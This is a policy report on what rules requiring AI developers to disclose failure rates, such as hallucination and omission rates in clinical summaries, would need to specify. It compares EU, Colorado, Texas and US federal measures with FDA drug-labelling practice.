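# Mandatory disclosure of AI failure modes before high-risk deployment: what the rules would need to specify

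## What is a failure-mode disclosure rule, and whom would it bind?

A failure-mode disclosure rule is a legal duty on companies that build AI systems. Before anyone uses a system whose errors can seriously harm people, its developer must state how the system fails, how often, and under what test conditions the developer measured this. The statement goes first to the organisation that will use the system, such as a hospital, bank or employer, though a rule could also require the developer to file it with a regulator or publish it. AI laws in the European Union and Colorado already impose some of these duties. The main reason for such a rule is that the buyer of an AI system usually knows much less about its errors than the seller knows or could find out.

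### Failure, hazard and harm

Suppose a hospital uses an AI system built on a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to draft 1,000 summaries of patients' records a day. Busy clinicians check the drafts before they enter the record. Sometimes the system invents a diagnosis or leaves out an allergy. This example is hypothetical, but similar errors have been reported. The medical news site MDedge quoted a cofounder of a clinical AI company on systems that wrote "no known drug allergies" for patients who had them.

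Each of these is a failure mode, a distinct way in which a system can go wrong. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) use the term more broadly in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, applying it to breakdowns at any stage of a system's life, including both a developer's careless data collection and a wrong sentence on the screen. A disclosure rule probably needs the narrower sense, because a developer can count wrong sentences in a test, but it is hard to see how it would count careless decisions.

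The invented diagnosis is a hallucination, meaning output that presents something false or unsupported as fact. The missing allergy is an omission. They need separate entries because one can fall while the other rises. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which 50 doctors compared 450 AI-written consultation notes with the transcripts behind them. When the researchers changed the AI's instructions on writing style, omissions fell and hallucinations rose slightly.

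A failure rate is the share of cases in which a stated failure occurs, so it means little until someone specifies what counts as a case. If 2% of the hospital's summaries contain an invented diagnosis or omit an allergy, about 20 summaries a day are faulty, or 7,300 a year. A rate of 2% of sentences would mean something different, because each summary can contain many sentences. Asgari and colleagues found hallucinations in 191 of 12,999 note sentences, a rate of 1.47%. Those sentences came from 450 notes, so there were about 42 hallucinated sentences for every 100 notes.

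A failure can create a hazard, which can then lead to harm. Suppose an AI system drafts a patient's summary and leaves out a penicillin allergy. The omission is the failure. If the clinician who checks the draft misses it, the summary reads as though the patient can safely take penicillin. This is a hazard, a situation that can injure someone. Harm occurs when a doctor prescribes penicillin and the patient reacts to it. That may never happen, because the patient may never need an antibiotic or may mention the allergy at the bedside. Severity is how serious the harm would be if the failure reached the patient, which for a drug allergy can mean death. The severity of an invented diagnosis varies more. An invented childhood ankle sprain would hurt hardly anyone, while an invented case of epilepsy could put a patient on drugs for years.

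The evidence suggests that the most frequent errors are often not the most severe. Asgari and colleagues called an error "major" if it could change diagnosis or treatment when left uncorrected. They rated 44% of hallucinations as major, against 17% of omissions, but omissions were so much more common that they still produced more major errors, 286 against 84. *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation* found that five of six fabrications at a Japanese hospital were major, compared with five of twelve errors of context, although these numbers are tiny. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* looked at 100 emergency visits and found that individual errors had a low potential for harm on average, but a low average doesn't rule out an occasional fatal error.

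In the example, the clinician's check is the safeguard that keeps a failure from causing harm. Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues (2026), in *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, surveyed 126 staff at a Romanian hospital. The 56 who used generative AI for documentation at least weekly said they checked about 70% of its output line by line, and those who trusted the tools more tended to check less. If staff in the example check at the same rate, and the 20 faulty drafts are as likely to be checked as the rest, about six a day enter the record without a line-by-line check.

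Even that assumes a line-by-line check catches everything, which seems optimistic. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, an audit of 50 drafts found one invention, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of six physicians deleted it, but the least experienced left it in. One invention is weak evidence, but *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* also suggests that errors survive review. After residents had edited both AI-drafted and physician-drafted summaries, attending physicians judged that the AI-drafted ones contained slightly more confabulations.

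A failure rate does not measure risk, which the AI Act defines as the probability of harm combined with its severity (European Commission, *Article 3* page). That probability depends heavily on what the hospital does with the drafts. A developer can measure how often its system drops an allergy in a test, but it can only guess how often a dropped allergy will injure someone in a ward it has never seen. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues warn that disclosure rules become unreliable when they rely too much on developers' forecasts of impact. This is a good reason to base a rule on failures and test conditions, and to leave the estimate of harm to someone who knows the setting.

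### Who knows what

The developer builds the system or puts it on the market; EU law calls this party the "provider". The deployer, here the hospital, uses the system in its work. The affected person is the patient, who did not choose the system and may not know that it exists. There are often two developers, because one company trains the language model and another builds the summary product on top of it. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), still in draft, would require the second company to pass the first company's documentation on to its own customers.

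The developer, the hospital and the patient each have different information about how the system can fail. The developer knows the model version, the instructions given to the model, the results of its own tests and the complaints of all its customers. It does not know this hospital's records or how rushed its staff are. The hospital knows both, but it sees only the errors that its clinicians catch. The patient would often spot an invented diagnosis at once if given the chance to read the summary, but does not see the other 999 summaries written that day. General awareness of AI failures helps only a little. In their survey of 960 people in the United States, Li and colleagues found that most recognised failures visible in the output, such as hallucination, but many were unaware of failures that begin with developers' choices about design and release.

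A hospital could in principle measure the failure rate itself, but the work is slow. A faulty draft reads as smoothly as a correct one, so somebody has to compare it with the source. Asgari and colleagues had two clinicians check every note and a senior clinician settle disagreements. Omissions take longer to find than inventions because the reader must go through the source as well as the summary. In that study the source ran to 49,590 sentences, nearly four times the length of the notes. Every hospital that bought the product would have to repeat this work, whereas the developer could do most of it once.

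The hospital cannot look the answer up either. Reported hallucination rates for medical summaries range from 1.47% to 61.6%, according to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting such studies. It cites a review of 30 studies, of which only two tested their systems on data from outside institutions and only one analysed the risks to patients. Published figures for one configuration also tell a buyer little about another. When Asgari and colleagues added a step in which the model first broke the transcript into separate facts, major hallucinations rose from 4 to 25 across 25 consultations. Usually only the developer knows which configuration is for sale, so the buyer has to rely on the vendor's word. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* lists misplaced trust in vendor assurances among the recurring patterns of failure in health-care AI.

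The developer has quite possibly never measured the rate either. A duty to disclose it would then require the developer to test for it, which may be most of the duty's value.

### Which uses count as high-risk

Lawmakers single out high-risk uses, where errors can seriously affect someone's health, safety, rights or livelihood, because a rule covering every AI system would overwhelm readers with disclosures about low-risk tools such as spell-checkers. The law usually lists the uses that count as high-risk.

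The EU's list, set out in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 6*, has two parts. The first covers AI that is itself a product under certain EU safety laws, or a safety component of one, where that product needs an outside assessment before sale. The second is an annex of sensitive uses, including employment, education and law enforcement. A system in the annex is exempt if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task, but a system that profiles people is never exempt. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers technology that materially influences a decision about a person's access to education, employment, housing, finance, insurance, health care or essential government services.

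Neither list clearly covers the hospital's summary system. Colorado excludes tools used solely to summarise or draft information for human review of administrative processing, and it also exempts summaries that contain no score, recommendation or other inference that materially influences a decision. A lawyer could argue that an invented diagnosis is such an inference, but the developer would have a strong case for exemption. In the EU, coverage probably depends on whether the system counts as a medical device. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) offer practical examples, and according to the law firm Osborne Clarke, emergency triage tools that qualify as medical devices fall under both the device rules and the AI Act. A tool that only tidies the record is harder to classify. A missing allergy can kill a patient whether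 or not the software made a "decision", so a disclosure rule that borrows either list should specify how it treats documentation tools.

The alternative is to base coverage on a model's size or capability. The AI Act does this in a separate set of duties for general-purpose models. It presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a count of arithmetic steps. This threshold is easy to apply because the developer can calculate the count before release. But Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, object that it may miss smaller systems embedded deep in critical infrastructure and catch large models that few institutions rely on. They add that large-scale hallucination can do wide damage even when the models involved are not the most advanced.

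The summary system illustrates their point, since a modest model could run it and still produce 20 faulty summaries a day. Failure rates pose a further difficulty because each applies only to a particular task. The same model might fail in 2% of patient summaries and 15% of legal searches. Lists of uses therefore seem the better trigger for this kind of rule. Model thresholds could still play a supporting role by obliging the makers of large models to give product builders what they need for their own statements.

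### Disclosure beside other regulatory tools

Guha and colleagues sort AI disclosures by whether they describe an institution's practices, a particular system, or a single output. A failure-mode disclosure describes a system, whereas a low-confidence warning beside a diagnosis in one summary would describe a single output. Failure-mode disclosure is easy to confuse with several other tools, which would apply quite differently to the hospital's system.

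| Tool | What it would mean for the summary system |
|---|---|
| Failure-mode disclosure | The developer states that 2% of summaries invent a diagnosis or omit an allergy, and how it measured this. The hospital may still buy. |
| Performance threshold | The developer may not sell the system if the rate is above a legal maximum, say 0.5%. |
| Licence | The developer needs an authority's permission before it sells at all. |
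| Incident report | Someone tells an authority after a missing allergy has seriously harmed a patient. |
| Notice of AI use | The patient learns that software drafted the summary, and nothing about its errors. |

A threshold or licence based on accuracy requires the same measurements as a disclosure, so a disclosure rule can serve as groundwork for either. Unlike them, it cannot stop a sale. If a developer discloses a 2% failure rate and a hospital buys the system anyway, neither has broken the rule.

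Incident reports begin with harm that has already occurred. The EU defines a serious incident by outcomes such as death or serious damage to health, so a faulty draft that a clinician corrects isn't counted. The reports also don't state how many times the system was used, so readers can't tell whether five injuries occurred over 10,000 summaries or ten million.

A notice telling people they are dealing with AI is the weakest of these tools and the first to take effect. According to the law firm Cooley, the EU's transparency duties, including disclosure by chatbots, have applied to new systems since August 2026, but amendments that year postponed the duties on high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Colorado's act also separates the two, with one section on what developers must tell deployers and another on what deployers must tell consumers.

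Disclosure appeals to lawmakers partly because it looks cheap, since the company gathers the information and the regulator only has to say what it wants. Guha and colleagues doubt that it stays cheap, because an agency needs some expertise to ask for the right things and often has to spend heavily to check whether the answers are true.

### The blanks a rule must fill

Suppose the developer states in its brochure that the summary system has "a hallucination rate of 2%". Even if this were true, the hospital might learn almost nothing from it. A rule requiring more informative disclosure would have to specify the following.

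- Which failures must the developer report? A hallucination rate covers invented diagnoses and may leave out missing allergies altogether.
- Which measure must it use? The 2% could refer to sentences or to whole summaries, and to every error or only the serious ones.
- Which tests count? Results from short consultations in English may not carry over to the thick files of elderly inpatients.
- How much evidence is enough? One faulty summary in 50 gives a rate of 2%, and so do 200 in 10,000.
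- Who receives the statement? The manager who signs the contract, the clinician who checks drafts at the end of a shift and the patient can each use different parts of it.
- Who checks it? The developer may have marked its own test, or an outsider may have repeated it.
- When must the developer update it? The model behind the product may change within months, and patients may suffer failures that no test produced.

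## What do AI laws already require developers to disclose about failures?

The European Union and Colorado both require developers to warn deployers about the limits of certain AI systems, but neither specifies a hallucination rate, a test or a maximum number of errors. The EU comes closer because it will require developers of high-risk systems to declare their systems' accuracy and the metric used to measure it. Colorado's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires a description of known limitations but no figures. The most precise legal treatment of a hallucination rate so far is probably a 2024 settlement between Texas and a company whose product did much the same job as the hospital's summary system.

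### Accuracy under the EU AI Act

The AI Act requires the developer of a high-risk system to write two documents. The instructions for use go to the deployer with the system. The technical documentation is much longer, and the developer keeps it for the authorities.

Article 13 requires the instructions to be "concise, complete, correct and clear" and comprehensible to the deployer, according to the European Commission's *Article 13* page. They must give the system's intended purpose, the level of accuracy the deployer can expect, and the metrics used to measure it. The developer must also describe any known and foreseeable circumstances that could affect accuracy, and any that could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, including through reasonably foreseeable misuse.

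A hospital would know most of what it needs to about the summary system if the instructions stated that 2% of summaries invent a diagnosis or omit an allergy, that the rate rises for patients with very long files, and that a clinician who signs drafts without opening the record will probably miss an omitted allergy.

Article 13 doesn't require a disclosure that useful, because the developer chooses the metric. With the results that Asgari and colleagues reported, a developer could truthfully declare either that 98.5% of sentences were free of hallucinations or that every 100 notes contained about 42 hallucinated sentences, and neither figure would include omissions. The product sounds almost finished in the first statement and in need of line-by-line checking in the second.

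A regulator could object that such a figure isn't "complete", or that a hospital can't use it. The wording of Article 13 gives that argument some support, but nobody can know whether it would succeed until the duty applies and an authority brings a case.

Article 13 requires some disclosures only "when appropriate", including the system's performance for specific groups of people and information about the data used in testing. The hospital would want both, but the developer is the first to judge whether they are appropriate.

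Article 15 requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and maintain it throughout their life, but it doesn't set a number. It also repeats that the developer must declare accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions, and it directs the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. Lawmakers presumably included the last provision because they knew suitable methods were scarce.

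The rules for technical documentation are more demanding. Article 11 requires the developer to prepare it before selling the system and keep it up to date, and Annex IV lists its contents. The developer must describe its testing procedures and test data, explain why its performance metrics suit the system, and include test reports signed and dated by the people responsible. It must also describe foreseeable unintended outcomes and state how accurate the system is for particular groups. This documentation is close to the statement of test conditions that a failure-mode rule would need.

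The hospital has no general right to see this file, which exists so that authorities can check compliance. EU lawmakers who want fuller disclosure could require developers to summarize the Annex IV test evidence in the instructions for use. Developers would have to write the summary but do little extra testing, because they must already hold the evidence.

Since August 2025, Article 53 has separately required makers of general-purpose models, such as the one underlying the summary system, to document their models' capabilities and limitations for companies that build on them. The documentation may help the system's developer decide which errors to look for, but it can't provide the 2% figure because the model's maker has not tested the finished product on patient records.

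### The postponement and the missing standards

The EU's high-risk duties do not apply yet. Most were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI (Regulation 2026/1744) postponed them. Cooley reports that the regulation came into force on 27 July. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, stand-alone systems in sensitive fields such as employment and education must comply from 2 December 2027, and AI embedded in products under EU safety law must comply from 2 August 2028. If the summary system counts as a medical device, the later date probably applies.

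The Omnibus seems to have delayed Article 13 without changing its wording, since the Commission's consolidated text shows no amendments to it. Developers therefore already know the requirements they will have to meet.

Some products may be exempt for longer, because under Article 111(2) a system already on the market before the relevant date generally comes under the high-risk duties only if its design later changes significantly. Cuatrecasas notes that the Omnibus clarifies this grace period. Under the Commission's original proposal, selling one unit before the date would have extended the grace period to later units of the same type and model. A developer that sold its summary system to one private hospital in July 2028 could then keep selling the unchanged design to others without Article 13 instructions. It is less clear how long an AI product would stay unchanged, since replacing its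 language model might well count as a significant design change.

The Act relies on technical standards to fill in details its articles leave open. Following them is voluntary, but a developer that meets a standard listed in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to have met the matching legal requirement. In 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards for the Act, including one on accuracy. Both bodies missed the original 2025 deadline, and the Commission cited the delay when it proposed postponing the high-risk duties in November 2025.

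Even a finished accuracy standard may not define "hallucination rate". It has to cover systems that screen job applicants and mark exams as well as systems used in hospitals, so it will more likely guide developers in choosing and reporting a metric than specify one for medical summaries. A rule requiring comparable figures from competing summary products would probably need to rely on a narrower standard or define the metric itself.

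### Known limitations in Colorado

Colorado has weakened its AI law. The law firm Wilson Sonsini explains that Senate Bill 26-189 replaced a 2024 act that would have required impact assessments and reports to the attorney general about discrimination. The 2024 act would also have required developers to tell deployers how they had evaluated a system's performance before offering it for sale, and the new act has no equivalent duty.

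Under the text published by the Colorado General Assembly, a developer must give each deployer a general statement of intended uses and known harmful uses, a description of the categories of training data, and instructions for use, monitoring and human review. It must also disclose "known limitations", including known risks and circumstances in which nobody should use the system, and notify deployers of material updates within a reasonable time.

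Because the act's requirement is limited to what is "known", a developer that has never counted invented diagnoses has no rate to disclose and no duty to start counting. It surely knows that language models hallucinate, so it would have to write something, but "outputs may contain inaccuracies" might be enough. The EU's wording is stronger because it extends to foreseeable circumstances and requires a tested level of accuracy.

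The draft rules that the Colorado Department of Law filed in August 2026 would tighten this somewhat. Draft Rule 5.2 requires disclosures that give deployers "a meaningful understanding and accurate expectations" of the system's known limitations and risks. A developer that had measured a 2% failure rate but wrote only that errors were "possible" would arguably leave deployers with inaccurate expectations. On that reading, the rule would require developers to disclose the failure rates they had measured, but wouldn't require them to measure any.

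In its explanation of the proposals, the Colorado Department of Law (2026) lists testing among the things that Rule 5 would clarify developers' duty to disclose, but the August version of Rule 5.2 does not require developers to describe tests. It does provide that a developer "should" include methods for monitoring the system, such as collecting and analysing aggregate data. A deployer could use those methods to estimate a failure rate, but only after it had started using the system on real people.

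The department seems to have been open to requiring more detail about known limitations. According to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, it asked for views on what form developers' information should take if the rules did so. The firm noted that employers rely on this information when deciding what to buy, so stronger disclosure could help them compare tools.

That benefit depends on when the information arrives. The act gives the right to a "deployer", which it defines as someone who deploys a covered system. An employer comparing products that screen job applicants has not deployed any of them, so it may have no clear right to the documents until it has chosen one. Article 13 has a similar weakness, because the instructions come with the system. A rule meant to inform purchases should require developers to give prospective customers the same information before they sign.

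Colorado's act would almost certainly not help the hospital. Besides the exclusions for summarising tools, it exempts organisations covered by HIPAA, the federal health-privacy law, and their business associates when they provide services to those organisations. Neither exemption applies to employment decisions. A Colorado hospital is normally a covered organisation, and a vendor that processes its patients' records is normally a business associate. The act also exempts medical devices overseen by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The hospital would still have to give patients a general notice that it uses advanced technologies, but the notice need not mention errors.

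The act therefore matters more for tools such as those that rank job applicants. Even there, a developer must make the disclosures only if the tool was marketed, configured, sold or licensed to materially influence a significant decision about a person. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, explains that under the department's interim draft of 6 October 2026, material influence is presumed when a decision-maker reviews an output about a person and reaches a result consistent with it. He objects that this confuses correlation with causation, because a recruiter may agree with the software for independent reasons.

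Crenshaw has a point, but a narrower test would also have drawbacks. If human agreement were enough to exempt a tool from the law, a developer could argue that its ranking system was exempt whenever a recruiter glanced at the results. The interim draft offers a compromise by letting companies rebut the presumption with evidence such as an independent review of substantial information.

### How firmly Colorado will enforce the act

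Colorado's attorney general has until 1 January 2027 to adopt rules on what deployers must tell people after an adverse decision and what rights those people have. Rules on developers' disclosures are optional, so developers' statutory duty to disclose known limitations doesn't depend on them. The attorney general's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* page lists a hearing for 26 October 2026. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that technology, banking and other business groups complained at the hearing about conflicts with existing laws and the short time left to prepare. EPIC, a privacy group, argued that many of the draft rules would let deployers keep avoiding responsibility.

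Accounts differ on whether Colorado can enforce its AI law. Scace (2026), in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, describes a federal court order of 27 April 2026 that blocked enforcement of the 2024 act while a lawsuit continued. In October, Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, wrote that enforcement was suspended after the AI company xAI sued over the earlier law. But the governor signed the replacement after the court's order, and on 20 November Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, still gave 1 January as the start date. It seems most likely that the duties will begin on time, with light enforcement at first.

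In a cover letter quoted by Crenshaw, the department promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies come into compliance. Crenshaw wanted a binding delay of at least twelve months after the final rules, because a policy statement doesn't bind the attorney general later. For deployers, the letter also suggests that a vague but honest description of limitations will carry little legal risk in 2027.

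The act also limits enforcement. Only the attorney general can enforce its disclosure duties. If a violation looks curable, the developer gets 60 days to fix it before the state can sue, unless the developer acted knowingly or repeatedly. The cure provision expires in 2030. For the 2026–27 budget year, the legislature gave the department $46,190 for the work, assuming it would need an extra 0.4 of a full-time employee. That might pay for reading some disclosures, but it is unlikely to pay for testing whether they are true.

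California's rules on automated decisions also take effect on 1 January 2027, but they mostly require different information. Zweifel-Keegan explains that before using the technology, businesses must tell people how it works, which categories of personal data affect its output, and what role a human plays. These disclosures would not necessarily tell a job applicant how often the tool misreads a CV.

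### The hallucination rate in the Texas settlement

Texas has used ordinary consumer-protection law to challenge an advertised hallucination rate. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold software that summarised patients' conditions and treatment for hospital staff, and advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. In September 2024 the state's attorney general announced a settlement with the company, having alleged that its accuracy claims were probably false and might have deceived hospitals.

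The denominator matters here too. At 1,000 summaries a day, one severe hallucination per 100,000 summaries would be one every 100 days. If the company had meant per 100,000 sentences, and its summaries had averaged 29 sentences like the notes in Asgari and colleagues' study, it would have been one every three or four days. "Severe" also needs a definition. In that study, about one sentence in 155 contained a major hallucination. The researchers tested a different system and used their own definition, so their result can't disprove the company's claim. But the company's claimed rate is hundreds of times lower, which raises questions about what it counted.

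Under the settlement, if Pieces advertises a metric for its products' output, it must either clearly disclose what the metric means and how the company calculated it, or hire an independent auditor and keep its marketing consistent with the auditor's findings. The agreement lasts five years and imposes no fine. Pieces denied breaking the law and said it had stated its hallucination rate accurately. No court ruled on the dispute, and the settlement did not establish the true rate.

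This is a good model for part of a disclosure rule. It requires the two pieces of information a hospital would need to examine an advertising claim, without making the state choose the metric. But a company that advertises no metric has nothing to define, so if lawmakers applied only this duty to the whole industry, some developers might remove numbers from their brochures.

The settlement partly fills the gap with a separate duty to warn customers. Pieces must give them documentation of known or reasonably knowable harmful uses and limitations, including risks to patients from inaccurate output. The documentation must also help users monitor for patterns of inaccuracy. "Reasonably knowable" is a better standard than Colorado's "known" because a developer can't avoid it by not looking for problems. But the settlement binds one company, so other developers can treat it only as a hint of how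 Texas might interpret its consumer law.

### Federal rules and a bargain over lawsuits

In the US, the federal health department's HTI-1 rule already requires some similar disclosures for hospital software. The rule, finalised in December 2023, applies to developers of certified electronic health-record systems. Hospitals have a financial reason to use certified systems because Medicare can otherwise cut their payments. Since January 2025, these developers have had to give users 31 items of information, called "source attributes", about each predictive decision-support tool they supply as part of their products.

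The attributes include the tool's purpose, uses the developer cautions against, the data used to develop it and its known risks. The developer must also report measures of validity and fairness on test data from the same source as the training data, and describe any validation on outside data. Separating the two is useful because a tool often performs worse at a new hospital than on records like those it was trained on. But the rule lets the developer choose the measures and mark some attributes as unavailable, including results from outside data.

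Whether HTI-1 covers the summary system depends partly on who sells it. If the hospital's record-system vendor supplies the tool within its certified product, the vendor might have to provide the attributes, but only if a summary counts as decision support. The rule's definition includes software that learns from data and produces an "analysis", and a patient summary is arguably an analysis. If the hospital buys the tool from an independent company, that company has no direct duty under HTI-1, and the record-system vendor only has to let users enter and view the attributes.

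In December 2025, the health department proposed removing the source attributes from its certification requirements as part of a wider deregulatory package. The change would weaken one of the few American rules that expressly call for performance measures from the makers of clinical AI.

A bill in Congress would instead reward disclosure with protection from some lawsuits. Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act, or RISE Act, in June 2025. It would shield developers from certain civil claims when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their AI products to serve clients. In return, developers would have to publish the specification that guides the model's behaviour and a model card, which describes things such as the system's training data, evaluation methods, performance and limitations.

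The bill would expressly require a developer seeking protection to tell professionals about the product's known limitations and failure modes and the fields in which its use is appropriate. It would have 30 days to update its documents after releasing a new version or discovering an important new failure. The protection would not cover recklessness or deliberate misconduct.

This would benefit the developer of the summary system considerably. Suppose it disclosed that the system sometimes omits allergies, and a patient later died because a doctor relied on a faulty draft. The developer might be immune, while the doctor and the hospital could still face a claim. Supporters could reasonably answer that the doctor can check the record and that disclosure gives them the warning they need. But there is evidence that busy staff leave a good share of drafts unchecked, so a warning may not be enough.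 The bill also doesn't require a particular metric or set a minimum test, so a developer might obtain protection with a rather uninformative model card.

### What frontier-model laws leave out

California, New York and Illinois have separate laws for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, but these laws address a different danger. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It focuses mainly on catastrophic risks, such as an AI system helping someone make a biological weapon or carrying out a major cyberattack.

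California's law requires developers to publish a transparency report before or when they release a new frontier model. The report covers the model's intended uses, supported languages, kinds of output and any general restrictions on its use. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outside evaluators were involved. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing to amendments modelled closely on California's law.

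California counts a risk as catastrophic only if a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An omitted allergy injures one patient at a time, so a model could contribute to hundreds of such injuries across many hospitals without any single incident reaching the threshold. The developer could therefore leave the model's hallucination rate out of its report, even if it described its biological-weapons tests at length.

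This division of labour is sensible if another law covers everyday failures. Some frontier risks are hard to express as a rate, and a hospital doesn't need a weapons assessment to decide whether to trust a patient summary. But legislators can't rely on frontier transparency reports to cover hallucinations.

### The requirements compared

The table compares the duties on developers, including the RISE Act's proposed conditions for legal protection.

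| Measure | Is a metric named? | Is a test method fixed? | Is a threshold set? | Who receives the information? | When? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Accuracy, but the developer chooses how to measure it | No, though standards may provide methods | Only an "appropriate" level | The deployer; authorities can obtain the technical file | With the system, from December 2027 or August 2028 |
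| Colorado SB 26-189 | No | No | No | The deployer | From January 2027, with notice of material updates |
| Pieces settlement | No, but the company must define any metric it advertises | No, but it must disclose its method or use an auditor | No | Customers and readers of its marketing | For five years from 2024 |
| RISE Act (proposed) | No, but the model card covers performance | No, but the card describes the evaluation | No | The public and professional users | Before deployment, with updates within 30 days |
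| HTI-1 | Validity and fairness, but the developer chooses the measures | No | No | Users of certified health software | Since January 2025; removal proposed that December |
| California frontier law | No | No | No | The public | Before or at release, since January 2026 |

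## How do drug regulators make companies report what can go wrong?

Drug regulators specify in advance much of what AI laws leave to the developer. In the United States, a company must test a new drug against a comparison group, give the FDA the results for individual patients, and describe the drug's harms on a label, under the headings and in the order that federal rules require. It must keep reporting harms for as long as it sells the drug. But the system has well-documented gaps, the worst of which let companies choose which trials doctors could read about.

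The history of fezolinetant shows how the reporting rules work together. Astellas sells the drug in the US as Veozah, a daily tablet for menopausal hot flushes. The FDA approved it in May 2023 and added its most prominent kind of warning 19 months later, after a patient suffered a worse liver injury than any in the trials.

### From protocol to approval

Before a trial enrols its first patient, the company writes a protocol that fixes who can take part, what they receive and which results will count as success. According to FDA's *Drug Trials Snapshots*, for example, fezolinetant had to reduce both the frequency and the severity of hot flushes more than a placebo did, at weeks 4 and 12. The reduction in frequency also had to exceed the placebo's by more than two hot flushes a day.

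A company that chooses its measures after seeing the results can often find one that makes its product look good. If a drug does nothing and the company tests 20 unrelated outcomes at the usual 5% significance level, it has a 64% chance of at least one apparent success. The developer of the hospital's summary system has the same freedom if it runs several evaluations and then picks a metric for its brochure.

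Astellas ran three trials. Two identical ones randomly assigned a total of 1,028 women to one of two doses or a placebo for 12 weeks, after which the placebo group also took the drug. The third tested safety and kept 1,831 women in their original groups for a year.

The placebo group is needed because people who take no drug also fall ill. In the year-long trial, 24 of the 609 women on the approved dose had diarrhoea, as did 16 of the 610 on placebo. The drug probably caused only about eight of the 24 cases, which a reader couldn't tell without the placebo figure. Raised liver enzymes, a possible sign of liver damage, appeared in 14 women on the drug and five on placebo.

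The hospital's 2% failure rate has no such comparison. Clinicians also forget allergies and copy down wrong diagnoses. If they did so in 3% of their own summaries, the AI system would be an improvement, but if they did so in 0.2%, it would fail ten times as often as they do. None of the AI laws discussed so far requires developers to report a comparison rate.

During a trial, investigators record every adverse event, meaning anything bad that happens to a participant, whether or not they think the drug caused it. The company and the FDA later decide which events count as adverse reactions, meaning those the drug may have caused. Because investigators record every event, reviewers can find patterns that no single doctor could see. In the fezolinetant trials, FDA reviewers noticed more cancers among women on the drug than among those on placebo, and more at the higher dose. They judged the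 evidence that the drug caused the cancers to be weak, because many had begun before treatment and the reviewers found no biological mechanism by which the drug would cause them. They also identified eight cases of liver injury that the drug had probably or possibly caused, none severe enough to cause jaundice.

The reviewers could do this because they had more than the company's summary. US rules require applicants to submit tabulated data on individual patients in the main trials, plus the full case records of those who died or dropped out because of an adverse event. FDA statisticians can then rerun the analysis. Under the EU's AI Act, by contrast, an authority might never ask to see the developer's test reports.

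### What the label must contain

A prescription drug's "label" is a long document for doctors. Section 201.57 of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2017) specifies which sections it must contain and in what order. The table lists the sections that deal most directly with risk, with the entries from the current fezolinetant label, Astellas' *Highlights of Prescribing Information*.

| Section | What the rule requires | What fezolinetant's label contains |
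|---|---|---|
| Boxed warning | The gravest risks, where the FDA demands a box | Liver injury, with instructions on blood tests and when to stop |
| Indications | Uses that substantial evidence supports | Moderate to severe hot flushes due to menopause |
| Contraindications | Situations in which the risk clearly outweighs any benefit | Cirrhosis, severe kidney disease, and certain drugs that slow its breakdown |
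| Warnings and precautions | Other significant hazards, and what to do about them | Liver tests before treatment and at set intervals over nine months |
| Adverse reactions in trials | Rates for the drug and its comparator, and how many people took it | Six reactions that affected at least 2% of women, beside the placebo rates |
| Reactions after approval | A separate list from reports in ordinary use | Serious liver injury within 40 days of starting |

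No other part of the label may suggest a use that is missing from the indications section. If doctors commonly prescribe the drug for a use that the evidence doesn't support, the FDA can make the company say so in the label. Under a similar rule, a developer that had tested its summary system only on short consultations could not present it as suitable for the long files of elderly inpatients.

Companies must list only known hazards as contraindications, not theoretical ones, and must write "None" if they know of none. This discourages them from padding the list to protect themselves, which Colorado's duty to disclose "known limitations" seems likely to encourage. For side effects, FDA's *Adverse Reactions Section of Labeling for Human Prescription Drug and Biological Products* (2006) likewise advises against listing every event ever reported, because long lists hide the important ones. A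 single case can be enough to list a serious reaction of a kind that drugs typically cause, but listing a rare and minor one requires strong evidence that the drug caused it. A list of AI failures could also require less evidence for more serious failures, so that one invented case of epilepsy would be listed but one misspelt street name would not.

Companies must also state on the label what they did not test. According to fezolinetant's label, its trials included too few women over 65 to show whether they respond differently, and no women with cirrhosis. FDA guidance tells companies to disclose and explain such gaps between groups of patients. An AI developer could easily disclose, for example, that it had not tested its system on patient records in Spanish, and the only cost would be some lost sales.

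Even a prescribed format leaves room for judgement. The British label, emc's *Veoza 45 mg film-coated tablets*, permits the drug for people with mild chronic liver impairment, while the American label rules it out for anyone with cirrhosis. The British label also lists a case of endometrial cancer as the most serious adverse reaction in the trials, but the American label's section on adverse reactions doesn't mention cancer.

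### Frequency classes and comparisons between trials

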